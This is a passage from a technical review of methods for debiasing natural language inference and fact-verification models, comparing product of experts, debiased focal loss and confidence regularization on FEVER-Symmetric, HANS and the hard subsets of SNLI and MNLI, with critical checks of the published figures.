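For FEVER, the bias-only model receives the claim without the evidence, and the main model is BERT. Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues also tested RUBi, a method from visual question answering that multiplies the main model's scores by a mask computed from the bias-only model.

| Training | FEVER | FEVER-Symmetric | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
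| Ordinary | 86.0% | 56.5% | |
| RUBi | 86.2% | 57.6% | +1.1 |
| Debiased focal loss, γ = 2 | 83.1% | 64.0% | +7.5 |
| Product of experts | 86.5% | 66.3% | +9.8 |

The product of experts is better on both measures. It gains almost 10 points without losing accuracy on ordinary data, where debiased focal loss loses about 3 points.

Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues attribute a gain of 5.1 points to Schuster and colleagues' weights, but they calculate it by subtracting their own baseline of 56.5% from the 61.6% that Schuster and colleagues reported. Against Schuster and colleagues' own baselines, the gain was 3.3 points in the original experiment and 4.2 in the repeated one.

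Baselines differ widely between papers. Ordinary BERT scores 55.1% (± 1.5) on the symmetric pairs in *Learning from others' mistakes* and 63.1% in *Towards Debiasing NLU Models from Unknown Biases*. The second paper reports 66.5% for Schuster and colleagues' method instead of 61.6%, so it probably uses a later version of the test set. That version has 708 development pairs and 712 test pairs, so researchers can tune settings without using the test data.

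Gains also vary between runs. *Learning from others' mistakes* trained BERT with product of experts, using TinyBERT as the bias-only model. Accuracy on the symmetric pairs rose to 60.0%, with a standard deviation of 3.3 points, while ordinary accuracy fell from 85.6% to 82.0%. Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues do not report a standard deviation for their FEVER results, so the 2-point difference between their two methods may not be reliable.

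The published scores seem to cover only the newly created pairs, not the 239 originals. If so, each original claim appears once, with the opposite of its FEVER label, and a model that relied on the claim alone could score below 50%. This could explain TinyBERT's score of 43.1%. Another possible explanation is that models trained on all of FEVER sometimes choose its third label, "not enough info", which is never correct on this test.

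### Results on the hard subsets of SNLI and MNLI

For inference, the bias-only model receives only the hypothesis. Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues used two main models, BERT and InferSent, an older network that encodes the premise and hypothesis separately before comparing them. They used Gururangan and colleagues' hard subset of SNLI and built a hard subset of MNLI by the same method. The MNLI figures below are for the development set whose genres do not occur in training.

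| Main model | Training | SNLI | SNLI hard | MNLI | MNLI hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | Ordinary | 90.5% | 80.5% | 84.5% | 77.6% |
| BERT | Debiased focal loss | 89.6% | 83.0% | 84.9% | 78.9% |
| BERT | Product of experts | 90.1% | 82.2% | 84.9% | 79.2% |
| InferSent | Ordinary | 84.2% | 68.9% | 70.0% | 56.5% |
| InferSent | Debiased focal loss | 73.5% | 73.1% | 61.1% | 59.1% |
| InferSent | Product of experts | 80.4% | 73.7% | 65.9% | 59.1% |

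For BERT, both methods raise accuracy on the hard subsets by 1 to 3 points and lower it on ordinary data by at most a point. InferSent gains more on SNLI's hard pairs, but debiased focal loss lowers its ordinary SNLI accuracy by 10.7 points. Product of experts gives a slightly larger gain on those pairs and lowers ordinary accuracy by only 3.9 points.

The hard subset makes up about a third of SNLI's test set, so accuracy on the other two thirds can be calculated from the two SNLI columns. On those easier pairs, debiased focal loss lowers InferSent's accuracy from about 92% to about 74%. InferSent is then about equally accurate on easy and hard pairs, as one would expect of a model that no longer benefits from the cue. But its accuracy on hard pairs rises by only 4 points, so most of the 18-point loss on easy pairs is not offset by better inference.

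The fixed weights may explain why debiased focal loss hurts performance more than the product does here. If the bias-only model gives the correct label a probability of 0.90, the pair keeps only 1% of its weight even if InferSent gets it wrong, whereas the product gives more weight to pairs that the main model gets wrong. BERT is probably affected less because it had already learned a lot about language before it was trained on SNLI.

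Because the cue is reversed on the hard subset, some of the gain there may come from over-correction at γ = 2 rather than from better use of the premise. The two effects cannot be distinguished from the scores alone.

RUBi improved BERT's score on SNLI's hard subset by only 0.1 points. Two earlier adversarial methods, which try to remove the cue from InferSent's sentence representations, scored 66.3% and 55.6% on the same subset, lower than ordinary training did. These scores support Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues' objection to adversarial methods.

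Because reweighting effectively reduces the amount of training data, *Towards Debiasing NLU Models from Unknown Biases* gradually restores the weight of the downweighted examples. It raises the bias-only model's probabilities to a power that falls steadily from 1 during training, then rescales them to sum to one. A power of 0 would make them uniform and restore ordinary training. The paper tested this schedule on Quora question pairs, using reweighting and a bias-only model trained on a small sample of the data. The schedule recovered some performance on ordinary data, raising the F1 score for non-duplicates from 86.7 to 88.6, but it also let some of the bias return, and the same score on PAWS fell from 69.9 to 61.8.

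### Results on HANS, and the effect of γ

For HANS, the bias-only model is a small network that receives features based on McCoy and colleagues' templates. Some of these features record whether all the hypothesis's words occur in the premise, whether the hypothesis is an unbroken stretch of it, whether it forms a complete branch of the premise's parse tree, and how many words the sentences share. Others use BERT to measure how similar the two sentences' words are. The table gives averages over four runs, with accuracy on entailed and non-entailed pairs averaged over the three template types.

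| Training | MNLI | HANS | Entailed pairs | Non-entailed pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 84.5% | 61.9% (± 1.9) | 98.4% | 25.4% |
| Product of experts | 84.2% | 66.3% (± 0.6) | 96.0% | 36.6% |
| Debiased focal loss, γ = 2 | 84.0% | 69.3% (± 0.2) | 90.0% | 48.5% |
| Debiased focal loss, γ = 3 | 82.8% | 72.0% (± 1.4) | not reported | not reported |

Debiased focal loss does better than the product here, whereas on FEVER it does worse. It gains 23 points on non-entailed pairs and loses 8 on entailed ones. The remaining errors are concentrated in the hardest templates. When the hypothesis is an unbroken stretch of the premise but does not follow from it, BERT's accuracy rises from 7% to only 24%.

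The standard deviation of 0.2 makes the method look more stable than it is. Within a single template type and label, accuracy varied between runs by 3 to 9 points. Runs that answered "entailment" less often must have gained about as much accuracy on the non-entailment half of HANS as they lost on the entailment half, so the average barely changed.

With the default γ of 2, debiased focal loss scores 69.3% on HANS, about the same as Clark and colleagues' reweighting (69.2%), which corresponds to γ = 1. Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues also tried 0.5, 1, 2, 3 and 4 and picked 3 because it did best on HANS. The 69.3% is therefore a fairer estimate of how well the method works when there are no examples of the failure to tune on. Raising γ from 2 to 3 increased the HANS score by 2.7 points and lowered the MNLI score by 1.2.

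For InferSent on SNLI, increasing γ lowered ordinary accuracy and, over a wide range of values, raised accuracy on the hard subset. γ thus sets how much ordinary accuracy to trade for robustness, but testing on data from the training distribution shows only the loss in ordinary accuracy.

To check the mechanism, Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues measured whether the main model and the bias-only model tend to have high losses on the same examples. Product of experts and debiased focal loss both reduced this correlation compared with ordinary training. Product of experts reduced it more on MNLI and debiased focal loss reduced it more on HANS, and each was also the more accurate method on that dataset. A lower correlation suggests that the main model relies less on the biases that the bias-only model captures, but it can also result from the main model getting easy examples wrong.

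Reweighting with γ = 1 remains a common point of comparison, and *DBR* (2025) includes it among its baselines.

### A reweighting method called product of experts

In *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference*, Aby Mathew (2026) reports almost no loss of ordinary accuracy on SNLI. The main model, a version of ELECTRA with 14 million parameters, scored 89.1%, compared with 89.3% after ordinary training. Despite the title, the method does not multiply the two models' predictions. It multiplies the main model's ordinary loss by a weight,

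w = 1 / (confidence^λ + ε), with λ = 1.5,

and then divides the weights by their average. Here ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero, and "confidence" is the highest probability that a hypothesis-only model gives to any label, whether or not that label is correct.

Using the highest probability defeats much of the purpose. If the bias-only model gives contradiction 0.90, the weight before averaging is 1.17 whether the correct label is contradiction or entailment. The method therefore reduces the weight of exceptions to the cue as much as the weight of examples that follow it. Among the 100 hypotheses with "no", contradictions would still make up 90% of the total weight. A weight that depends only on the hypothesis cannot change how often each label goes with that hypothesis. It can only make the main model train less on hypotheses with strong cues.

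The weights printed in the paper do not follow from the formula. For confidences of 0.38 and 0.91, the paper lists weights of 2.74 and 0.27, a ratio of about 10 to 1. The formula gives 4.27 and 1.15, a ratio of 3.7 to 1. Dividing both by the average does not change this ratio. No other value of λ would produce all four weights the paper lists.

Mathew describes λ = 1.5 as the best setting, but the figure comparing different values is, according to its caption, a "simulated ablation study" of the parameter's theoretical effect, so it provides no experimental evidence for that choice.

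The main evidence of debiasing is that the main model agreed with the hypothesis-only model on 45.0% of test pairs, down from 49.9%. The paper gives the hypothesis-only model's accuracy as 57.7% in some places and 45.8% in another. The 57.7% figure cannot apply to the same predictions, because the main model was right on 89.1% of the pairs, so the two models would have to agree on at least 46.8%.

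Mathew did not test the model on HANS or a hard subset. On 150 SNLI test pairs with both a negation and high word overlap, accuracy was 82.7%, compared with 78.9% after ordinary training, a difference of about six pairs.

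## Correcting two known biases at once, and transfer to other datasets

A bias-only model should correct only for the cues it has learned. A hypothesis-only model, for instance, is unlikely to stop the main model from treating word overlap as a sign of entailment. MNLI contains both hypothesis-only and word-overlap cues, so Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues extended product of experts and debiased focal loss to use several bias-only models. They also tested whether correcting for SNLI's cues helps on other datasets.

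### Two ways to combine bias-only models

The joint product of experts multiplies the probabilities of every bias-only model with those of the main model. With a hypothesis-only model B₁ and an overlap model B₂, the combined prediction is

C(k) = B₁(k) · B₂(k) · M(k) / Σⱼ B₁(j) · B₂(j) · M(j).

As before, this amounts to adding the models' scores before the softmax.

The joint debiased focal loss averages the bias-only models' scores and applies the softmax to the average. The resulting probability of the correct label, B(y), goes into the usual weight, (1 − B(y))^γ. With two models, averaging halves the influence of each. If one favors contradiction over entailment by 18 to 1 and the other favors neither, the combined odds are √18 to 1, or about 4.2 to 1, in favor of contradiction.

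In the running example, the hypothesis contains "no", and the hypothesis-only model assigns a probability of 0.90 to the correct label, contradiction. The table shows how an overlap model changes the joint prediction of the two bias-only models.

| Overlap model's prediction | Contradiction, scores added | Contradiction, scores averaged | Focal weight, γ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No overlap model | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.01 |
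| 1/3 for each label | 0.90 | 0.68 | 0.10 |
| Contradiction 0.45, neutral 0.45, entailment 0.10 | 0.94 | 0.74 | 0.07 |
| Entailment 0.80, contradiction 0.10, neutral 0.10 | 0.67 | 0.53 | 0.22 |

Adding an uninformative overlap model does not change the product, but it multiplies the example's weight in the focal loss by ten. Each added bias-only model therefore weakens the focal loss's correction for the others, unless γ also increases. The product, however, counts the same evidence twice if both bias-only models use it. For example, a "no" that occurs only in the hypothesis also lowers the word overlap.

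Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues used separate biased models instead of giving one classifier all the biased features, so that it would not learn relations between the features. Some of those relations are part of the task itself. If the hypothesis contains "not" and all its words occur in the premise, the premise contains "not" as well, which makes contradiction less likely. A classifier with both kinds of feature could learn this, and training would then do less to teach it to the main model. However, separate models miss any bias that appears only when two features occur together.

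### Hypothesis cues and word overlap in MNLI

Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues trained BERT on MNLI with a hypothesis-only model, an overlap model, or both. The table gives accuracy on the development set with unfamiliar genres, on that set's hard subset, and on HANS. It includes standard deviations for HANS where they reported them.

| Bias corrected | Method | MNLI | MNLI hard | HANS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
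| None | Ordinary training | 84.5% | 77.6% | 61.9% (± 1.9) |
| Hypothesis cues | Product of experts | 84.9% | 79.2% | 60.4% |
| Hypothesis cues | Debiased focal loss | 84.9% | 78.9% | 60.6% |
| Word overlap | Product of experts | 84.6% | 77.9% | 66.3% (± 0.6) |
| Word overlap | Debiased focal loss | 84.3% | 77.7% | 69.3% (± 0.2) |
| Both | Product of experts | 84.4% | 78.6% | 68.0% (± 1.2) |
| Both | Debiased focal loss | 84.5% | 78.4% | 69.1% (± 0.7) |

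Each correction helped mainly on the test for its own bias. Correcting for hypothesis cues slightly lowered accuracy on HANS, and correcting for overlap raised accuracy on the hard subset by less than half a point.

Joint training kept most of both gains. The joint product gained 1.1 points on the hard subset, down from 1.7. It gained 6.2 points on HANS, more than the product gained from the overlap model alone. The joint focal loss gained 0.8 points on the hard subset and 7.2 on HANS, so halving the overlap model's influence did little harm on HANS.

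The small drop on HANS after correcting for hypothesis cues may be chance, since it is smaller than the standard deviation of ordinary training. If it is real, one cue may have been offsetting another. Alavi (2026), in *Peel, Don't Whack*, analyzes this effect in a simplified linear model that sums the contributions of the true signal and each cue. Suppose the true signal contributes 3, a word in the hypothesis 2, and word overlap 4. On a pair where the word points to the correct label and overlap to the wrong one, the total is 3 + 2 − 4 = 1, and the model is right. Without the word's contribution, the total is 3 − 4 = −1, and the model is wrong. In this analysis, accuracy on the worst-off group of examples never falls, but accuracy on other groups can. Alavi studied edits to the training inputs and tested the theory on images, so the results are only weak evidence about bias-only models.

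In *MiMu*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) similarly warn that removing a weak cue could increase reliance on a stronger one. They infer this from image classifiers that relied heavily on backgrounds, but less so when the training images also had watermarks.

Joint training does not always work this well. *An Empirical Study on Model-agnostic Debiasing Strategies for Robust Natural Language Inference* (Liu, Zheng and colleagues, 2020) combined an overlap model, a hypothesis-only model and a model that receives only sentence lengths. BERT scored 63.8% on HANS with ordinary training and 71.0% with a product that included only the overlap model. With all three bias-only models in the product, it scored 61.5%, and its MNLI accuracy fell from 83.5% to 81.2%. The length model may be the cause, because correcting for length alone lowered the HANS score to 59.5%.

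Liu and colleagues did better by reweighting for each bias in a separate main model and combining the three models' predictions at test time. The combination scored 72.5% on HANS and 84.5% on MNLI. However, it triples the compute needed to run the classifier, and they did not compare it with a combination of three ordinary BERT models, which might also beat a single one.

Changing the data can also address several biases at once. *Generating Data to Mitigate Spurious Correlations in Natural Language Inference Datasets* (2022) uses a language model to write new training pairs, then filters out those that strengthen the link between the label and features such as single words, hypothesis length and overlap. With the version that did best on HANS, BERT's accuracy rose from 54.4% to 67.7% on HANS and from 76.4% to 78.9% on MNLI's hard subset, but its ordinary MNLI accuracy fell from 83.9% to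 82.6%.

### A conflicting result on HANS

BERT did much better on HANS when He et al. corrected for hypothesis cues. They trained it on MNLI using DRiFt, their version of product of experts, with a hypothesis-only bias model. They measured F1 for non-entailed pairs, which combines the share of those pairs that the model finds with the share of its "non-entailment" answers that are correct. F1 rose from 7.8 to 79.8 when the hypothesis reused the premise's words without copying an unbroken stretch, from 0.4 to 23.7 when it was an unbroken stretch of the premise, and from 11.9 to 40.8 when it was a complete clause of the premise.

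F1 for entailed pairs rose too, so BERT had not simply started to answer "non-entailment" more often. The older networks gained far less on the reused-word templates, where DA went from 0.5 to 1.7 and ESIM from 3.2 to 10.5.

He et al. say that their hypothesis-only model captures no overlap bias, which makes the gain surprising. The model could still have an indirect effect. HANS hypotheses are short, plain statements, and judging by the F1 scores, the hypothesis-only model answered "entailment" for nearly 60% of the pairs in these templates, although only about a third of MNLI's pairs have that label. Steering BERT away from those answers could make it less likely to choose entailment. But the same should happen in Karimi Mahabadi et al.'s experiment, where the HANS score did not improve.

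The choice of metric explains little of the disagreement. Because HANS is balanced, we can convert the F1 scores to accuracy. BERT's accuracy rose from about 4% to 69% on the non-entailed pairs with reused words, and from about 52% to 67% on HANS as a whole. That is a gain of 15 points, compared with a loss of 1.5 points in the other experiment.

Variation between training runs could explain more of the difference. On the same kind of non-entailed pair, Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues' ordinary BERT was already right 49% of the time. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) trained BERT on MNLI 100 times, changing only the order of the examples and the starting weights of the final layer. Accuracy on MNLI stayed between 83.6% and 84.8%, but accuracy on these pairs ranged from 5% to 55%. The two ordinary models were therefore near opposite ends of that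 range, and He and colleagues' model had much more room to improve.

Their debiased model scored 69%, above the whole range, so it was probably not just a lucky run of ordinary training. But debiased models also vary between runs. In *Learning from others' mistakes*, product of experts with TinyBERT averaged 74.6% on these pairs over six runs, with a standard deviation of 10.5 points. *Debiasing Methods in Natural Language Understanding Make Bias More Accessible* (2021) trains every model with five random seeds because of such variation. He and colleagues report no spread for their HANS results, and Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues report none for their hypothesis-only corrections.

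The amount of training also differed. For DRiFt, He and colleagues doubled BERT's training to eight passes, while Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues used three passes for every method. Without an ordinary BERT trained for eight passes, we can't tell how much of the gain came from the extra training.

The bias-only models also differed in strength. Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues trained a small classifier on top of the main model's BERT, whereas He and colleagues fine-tuned a whole BERT on the hypotheses. Liu and colleagues used a RoBERTa model that labeled 60.4% of MNLI pairs correctly from the hypothesis, compared with 52.5% for He and colleagues' model. Liu and colleagues' HANS score stayed at 63.8% with the product and rose to 65.7% with reweighting, even though a stronger bias-only model might capture more of what makes HANS hypotheses look like entailments.

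That result is weaker evidence than it looks, because the correction did little about the hypothesis cues it targeted. On SNLI's hard subset, the product lowered accuracy from 72.2% to 71.8%, and reweighting raised it to only 72.6%. So we can't infer much from it about how a successful correction would do on HANS.

The balance between the two models' losses may also matter. *Generating Data to Mitigate Spurious Correlations in Natural Language Inference Datasets* reused Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues' code and found the results "very sensitive" to the weights on the bias-only predictions and on the bias-only model's own loss. The best weights for HANS differed from those for the hard subsets.

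These experiments differ in several ways at once, so researchers cannot determine the cause from them. To do so, they would need to compare the two bias-only models over many runs, with the same main model and the same amount of training.

### Transfer from SNLI to twelve datasets

HANS and the hard subsets target particular cues. To see whether debiasing helps more generally, Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues trained BERT on SNLI, corrected it for hypothesis cues, and tested it on twelve other test sets. These included MNLI's two development sets, science questions (SciTail), pairs adapted from other language tasks, and Quora question pairs, with duplicates counted as entailment.

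| Test set | Ordinary training | Debiased focal loss | Product of experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| SICK | 57.1% | 57.9% | 57.3% |
| AddOneRTE | 87.3% | 88.9% | 87.9% |
| Definite Pronoun Resolution | 49.5% | 50.7% | 50.1% |
| Semantic Proto-Roles | 59.9% | 61.4% | 62.5% |
| FrameNet Plus | 53.2% | 54.8% | 53.5% |
| JOCI | 50.1% | 51.1% | 50.9% |
| Multiple Premise Entailment | 69.5% | 70.2% | 70.1% |
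| SciTail | 67.6% | 69.3% | 71.4% |
| GLUE diagnostic set | 54.1% | 54.8% | 54.7% |
| Quora question pairs | 67.8% | 69.3% | 68.6% |
| MNLI, familiar genres | 74.4% | 73.6% | 73.6% |
| MNLI, unfamiliar genres | 74.0% | 74.0% | 73.5% |

Scores rose by 0.2 to 3.8 points on every dataset except MNLI. The average gain was 1.2 points with debiased focal loss and 1.1 with product of experts. Product of experts gained less than a point on eight of the ten datasets. Scores on MNLI did not improve and fell by up to 0.8 points. Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues expected no improvement on MNLI because its hypotheses contain much the same cues as SNLI's, so a model that uses those cues still benefits.

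For each target dataset, they chose the debiasing strength from seven values using that target's development data. For MNLI they tuned on one development set and tested on the other, and for the GLUE diagnostic set they tuned on MNLI. They argue that this is necessary because datasets share SNLI's biases to different degrees. But only someone with labeled examples from the new dataset can get these gains. Tuning also let them pick the best of seven debiased models for each target, while they had only one ordinary model to compare against. They report no standard deviations, so gains of half a point could easily be noise.

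Which datasets improve also depends on the main model. With InferSent, the older network, the product lowered accuracy on SciTail, where BERT had gained the most, from 64.3% to 63.2%. It raised accuracy on Semantic Proto-Roles from 41.3% to 50.5%.

Results are less favorable to debiasing without tuning on the target datasets. Liu and colleagues trained BERT on MNLI and averaged its scores on SICK, SciTail, the GLUE diagnostic set and RTE, another inference dataset. The average was 58.0 with ordinary training, 56.6 to 57.9 with corrections for a single bias, and 55.9 with the product with three bias-only models. The lack of tuning and the different training set could both be part of the reason.

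*Towards Debiasing NLU Models from Unknown Biases* tested on the same four target datasets, also without tuning on them. It used confidence regularization, which makes the main model less certain on biased examples, to correct an MNLI-trained BERT for word overlap. Accuracy rose by 1.2 points on SICK and 1.4 on SciTail but fell by 0.5 on RTE and 0.6 on the diagnostic set. When the bias-only model was instead a BERT trained on a small sample of MNLI, accuracy rose on all four, by 3.0 points on SICK and about half a point on each of the others. That weak BERT had picked up both overlap and hypothesis cues, so correcting for a wider range of biases may transfer more evenly than correcting for a single named bias.

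## Confidence regularization: lowering certainty on biased examples

Product of experts and example reweighting both make the main model learn less from examples that the bias-only model solves. Confidence regularization keeps those examples at full weight but changes the target so that the main model learns to predict the correct label with less certainty. Utama, Moosavi and Gurevych introduced it in *Mind the Trade-off* to improve out-of-distribution accuracy without losing accuracy on ordinary data.

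They argue that a model that has really improved at a task should still solve the easy examples it solved before, including those that contain the cue. In one of their MNLI pairs, the premise is "The air defense of America began with this call" and the hypothesis is "This call began the air defense of America". The sentences share all their words, so a model that relies on word overlap correctly predicts entailment. A debiased model should give the same answer, but product of experts gives it little training signal from such a pair.

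### Training on another model's probabilities

The method builds on distillation, in which a student model learns to reproduce the probability that a teacher model assigns to each label. In ordinary training, the target is 1 for the correct label and 0 for every other label. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, used distillation to transfer what a large model had learned to a smaller one. The teacher's probabilities carry more information than the label does. If a teacher gives entailment 0.70, neutral 0.28 and contradiction 0.02, the student learns that the sentence pair is much closer to neutral than to contradiction.

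In confidence regularization, the teacher and the student are both BERT models of the same size, an arrangement called self-distillation. The procedure has four steps.

1. Train a bias-only model on the known cue.
2. Train the teacher on the full input in the ordinary way.
3. For each training example, flatten the teacher's probabilities. The more probability the bias-only model gives to the correct label, the stronger the flattening.
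4. Train a new BERT, the main model, on the flattened probabilities. Discard the other two models.

The third step uses one number per example, β, which is the bias-only model's probability for the correct label, written B(y) in the earlier formulas. If T(k) is the teacher's probability for label k, the new target is

S(k) = T(k)^(1−β) / Σⱼ T(j)^(1−β).

The main model then minimizes the cross-entropy with these targets:

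L = −Σₖ S(k) · log M(k).

When β is 0, the exponent is 1 and the teacher's probabilities don't change. When β is 1, the exponent is 0 and every label gets the same target. The targets stay fixed during training, so they can be computed in a single pass over the data, but the whole procedure trains BERT twice.

### A worked example

Suppose again that the hypothesis contains "no", the correct label is contradiction, and the bias-only model gives that label a probability of 0.90, so the exponent is 0.10. Suppose also that the teacher gives contradiction 0.90 and the other labels 0.05 each.

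| | Contradiction | Entailment | Neutral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher, T | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Raised to the power 0.10 | 0.990 | 0.741 | 0.741 |
| Target after rescaling, S | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.30 |

Contradiction is 18 times as probable as entailment in the teacher's output, but only 1.3 times as probable in the target. Raising probabilities to a positive power never changes their order, so contradiction is still the most probable label and the example still trains the main model toward the right answer.

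The next table shows the target for the correct label at other values of β, for this teacher and for a more confident one. Both teachers split the remaining probability equally between the wrong labels.

| β | Target if the teacher gives 0.90 | Target if the teacher gives 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.89 | 0.99 |
| 1/3 | 0.77 | 0.94 |
| 0.50 | 0.68 | 0.88 |
| 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.46 |
| 1 | 0.33 | 0.33 |

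When the bias-only model can't predict the label from the bias, it assigns each of the three labels a probability of 1/3. Product of experts then trains the main model in the ordinary way, but confidence regularization still lowers the target from 0.90 to 0.77. It therefore reduces certainty somewhat on nearly all examples, and most on the biased ones.

The flattening is equivalent to dividing the teacher's scores by a temperature of 1/(1 − β) before the softmax, which is 10 in the worked example. *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* also uses a high temperature, but applies it to both the teacher and the student during training. After training, the student predicts at the normal temperature, so it need not be less certain than the teacher. Confidence regularization raises only the teacher's temperature, so the main model learns to predict the flattened probabilities.

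### What the flattened targets teach

The push on the main model's score for label k is

gradient on v(k) = S(k) − M(k).

This is the ordinary gradient, except that the flattened target replaces the 1 or 0 for each label. The table compares how strongly three methods push the contradiction score in the worked example, assuming the main model's remaining probability is split evenly.

| Main model's probability of contradiction | Ordinary training | Product of experts | Confidence regularization |
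|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | +0.90 | +0.33 | +0.30 |
| 0.33 | +0.67 | +0.10 | +0.07 |
| 0.60 | +0.40 | +0.04 | −0.20 |
| 0.90 | +0.10 | +0.01 | −0.50 |

The product and confidence regularization have similar effects while the main model is wrong or undecided. Once the main model becomes confident, the product has almost no further effect on it, whereas confidence regularization lowers its confidence towards 0.40.

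The 100 hypotheses with "no" from the earlier calculation, 90 of which are contradictions, show how much the main model still learns from the cue. Suppose that nothing else about the pairs helps the main model, and that the teacher, having fitted the training data, gives the correct label a probability of 0.90 on all 100. The target probability for contradiction is then 0.40 on the 90 contradictions and about 0.06 on the other ten pairs. The main model learns to predict the average, 0.37. It would predict 0.90 after ordinary training and 0.33 with product of experts. If the teacher instead gave the correct label a probability of 0.99, the average would be 0.41.

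The result is worse if the teacher has followed the cue on the ten exceptions. It then gives contradiction a probability of 0.90 on those too, and because β is only 0.05 there, the flattening hardly changes this wrong answer. The main model settles at 0.45. The correct label enters the loss only through β, so nothing else corrects the teacher's mistake. *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* recommends adding a small term that rewards the student for predicting the true labels, but confidence regularization doesn't include one.

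In all three cases, the cue becomes much weaker but still favors "contradiction". A main model with no other evidence would still give that answer, but modest evidence from the premise could now change it.

### Results on MNLI and HANS

For word overlap, Utama and colleagues used a bias-only model consisting of a small network with Clark and colleagues' overlap features. They used the same model in all three debiasing methods and averaged five runs of each method. The last three columns give accuracy for each type of HANS template.

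| Method | MNLI | HANS | Shared words only | Unbroken stretch | Complete clause |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 84.3% | 61.1% (± 1.1) | 72.4% | 52.7% | 57.9% |
| Learned-mixin +H | 84.0% | 64.9% (± 2.4) | 77.5% | 54.1% | 63.2% |
| Product of experts | 82.8% | 69.2% (± 2.6) | 72.9% | 65.3% | 69.6% |
| Confidence regularization | 84.3% | 69.1% (± 1.2) | 73.3% | 66.5% | 67.2% |

Confidence regularization and product of experts both gained 8 points on HANS, but product of experts lost 1.5 points on MNLI while confidence regularization lost none. Confidence regularization's HANS scores also varied less between runs.

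Most of the gain came from pairs where the hypothesis consists of consecutive words from the premise or is a complete clause from it. On non-entailed pairs of the first kind, ordinary BERT was right 5.6% of the time, the product 36.0% and confidence regularization 43.0%. Together with the averages in the table, these figures imply that confidence regularization still got about 90% of the entailed pairs of that kind right, and the product about 95%. These estimates are rough because the accuracies for non-entailed pairs may come from a single run of each method, but they suggest that neither method improved simply by always answering "non-entailment".

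Utama and colleagues found that the product of experts loses accuracy on MNLI mostly on examples that the bias-only model solves. Adding the bias-only model's predictions back at test time returned MNLI accuracy to BERT's original level but removed the gain on HANS. The main model had not learned to do the bias-only model's part of the task alone. Confidence regularization avoids this because the main model has to learn the correct label for every example itself.

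### Hypothesis cues and the hard subsets

The product did better on hypothesis cues, where the bias-only model was a recurrent network that read only the hypothesis. The table gives accuracy on MNLI's two development sets and on the two hard subsets.

| Method | MNLI, familiar genres | MNLI, unfamiliar genres | Hard, familiar genres | Hard, unfamiliar genres |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 84.3% | 84.7% | 76.8% | 75.9% |
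| Learned-mixin +H | 80.5% | 81.2% | 79.2% | 78.2% |
| Product of experts | 83.5% | 83.8% | 79.8% | 78.7% |
| Confidence regularization | 84.6% | 85.0% | 78.3% | 77.3% |

Confidence regularization gained about 1.5 points on the hard subsets, half as much as product of experts did. It again kept ordinary accuracy, while product of experts lost just under a point and learned-mixin lost more than three.

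The calculation with the 100 hypotheses may explain the smaller gain. The cue gives the wrong answer on every hard pair, so any remaining reliance on it lowers accuracy there. Confidence regularization keeps the cue's effect in its original direction, while the product removes or even reverses it. Part of the product's lead may therefore come from over-correction, which raises accuracy on the hard subsets.

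The advantage on ordinary data is also less certain than it appears from the development scores. On the familiar genres in MNLI's hidden test sets, confidence regularization scored 84.1%, below ordinary BERT's 84.6% but above the 82.8% for the product of experts. On unfamiliar genres, it scored 84.2%, compared with 83.3% for BERT and 84.1% for the product of experts. Because the test server limits submissions, these scores come from one model per method, the one with the median out-of-distribution result.

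### Results on fact verification

For FEVER, the bias-only model was a small classifier that received the claim as a single vector built from the vectors of its words. Utama and colleagues tested on both versions of FEVER-Symmetric. They also tested Schuster and colleagues' phrase-based weights, which don't require a bias-only model.

| Method | FEVER | FEVER-Symmetric, version 1 | FEVER-Symmetric, version 2 |
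|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 85.8% | 57.9% (± 1.1) | 64.4% (± 0.6) |
| Learned-mixin +H | 83.1% | 60.4% (± 2.4) | 64.9% (± 1.6) |
| Product of experts | 83.3% | 61.7% (± 1.5) | 65.5% (± 0.7) |
| Phrase-based weights | 85.5% | 61.7% (± 1.1) | 66.5% (± 1.3) |
| Confidence regularization | 86.4% | 60.5% (± 0.4) | 66.2% (± 0.6) |

All four methods gained between 0.5 and 4 points on the symmetric pairs, and the differences between them are about the size of the variation between runs. They differ more clearly on ordinary data, where confidence regularization gained 0.6 points and the product lost 2.5. The phrase-based weights did nearly as well as confidence regularization on ordinary data and slightly better on the symmetric pairs, so on this task confidence regularization has little advantage over a simpler method that trains BERT only once.

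The small gain on ordinary FEVER data may come mostly from weakening the main model's preference for "supports", the most common training label, rather than from better verification. A claim-only model tends to be more confident when "supports" is correct, so the flattening is stronger on those examples. The weaker preference helps because the development set is balanced.

### Separating distillation from flattening

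Distillation alone can improve a model, so the gain on HANS might not come from the flattening. To check, Utama and colleagues trained two reduced versions of the method. One distilled the teacher's probabilities without flattening them. The other used the ordinary labels but weighted each example's loss by the flattened probability of its correct label, S(y), divided by the sum of these values over the batch.

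| Training | MNLI | HANS |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 84.3% | 61.1% |
| Distillation alone | 84.6% | 64.4% |
| Reweighting alone | 84.7% | 65.3% |
| Full method | 84.3% | 69.1% |

The two reduced versions gained 3.3 and 4.2 points, which together nearly equal the full 8-point improvement. The paper concludes that both parts are necessary.

The reweighting in this test was much milder than Clark and colleagues'. In the worked example, a contradiction that follows the cue has a weight of 0.40 before the division, compared with 0.10 under Clark and colleagues' formula. An entailment that breaks the cue has a weight of 0.89 if the teacher is right, compared with 0.95 under theirs. S(y) is also small when the teacher is wrong, so an exception that the teacher misclassifies would get a weight of only 0.06, less than a pair that follows the cue. With their formula, Clark and colleagues reached 69.2%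 on HANS, though MNLI accuracy fell by 0.7 points. The ablation therefore shows that this form of reweighting explains only half the gain, but it is weak evidence about reweighting in general.

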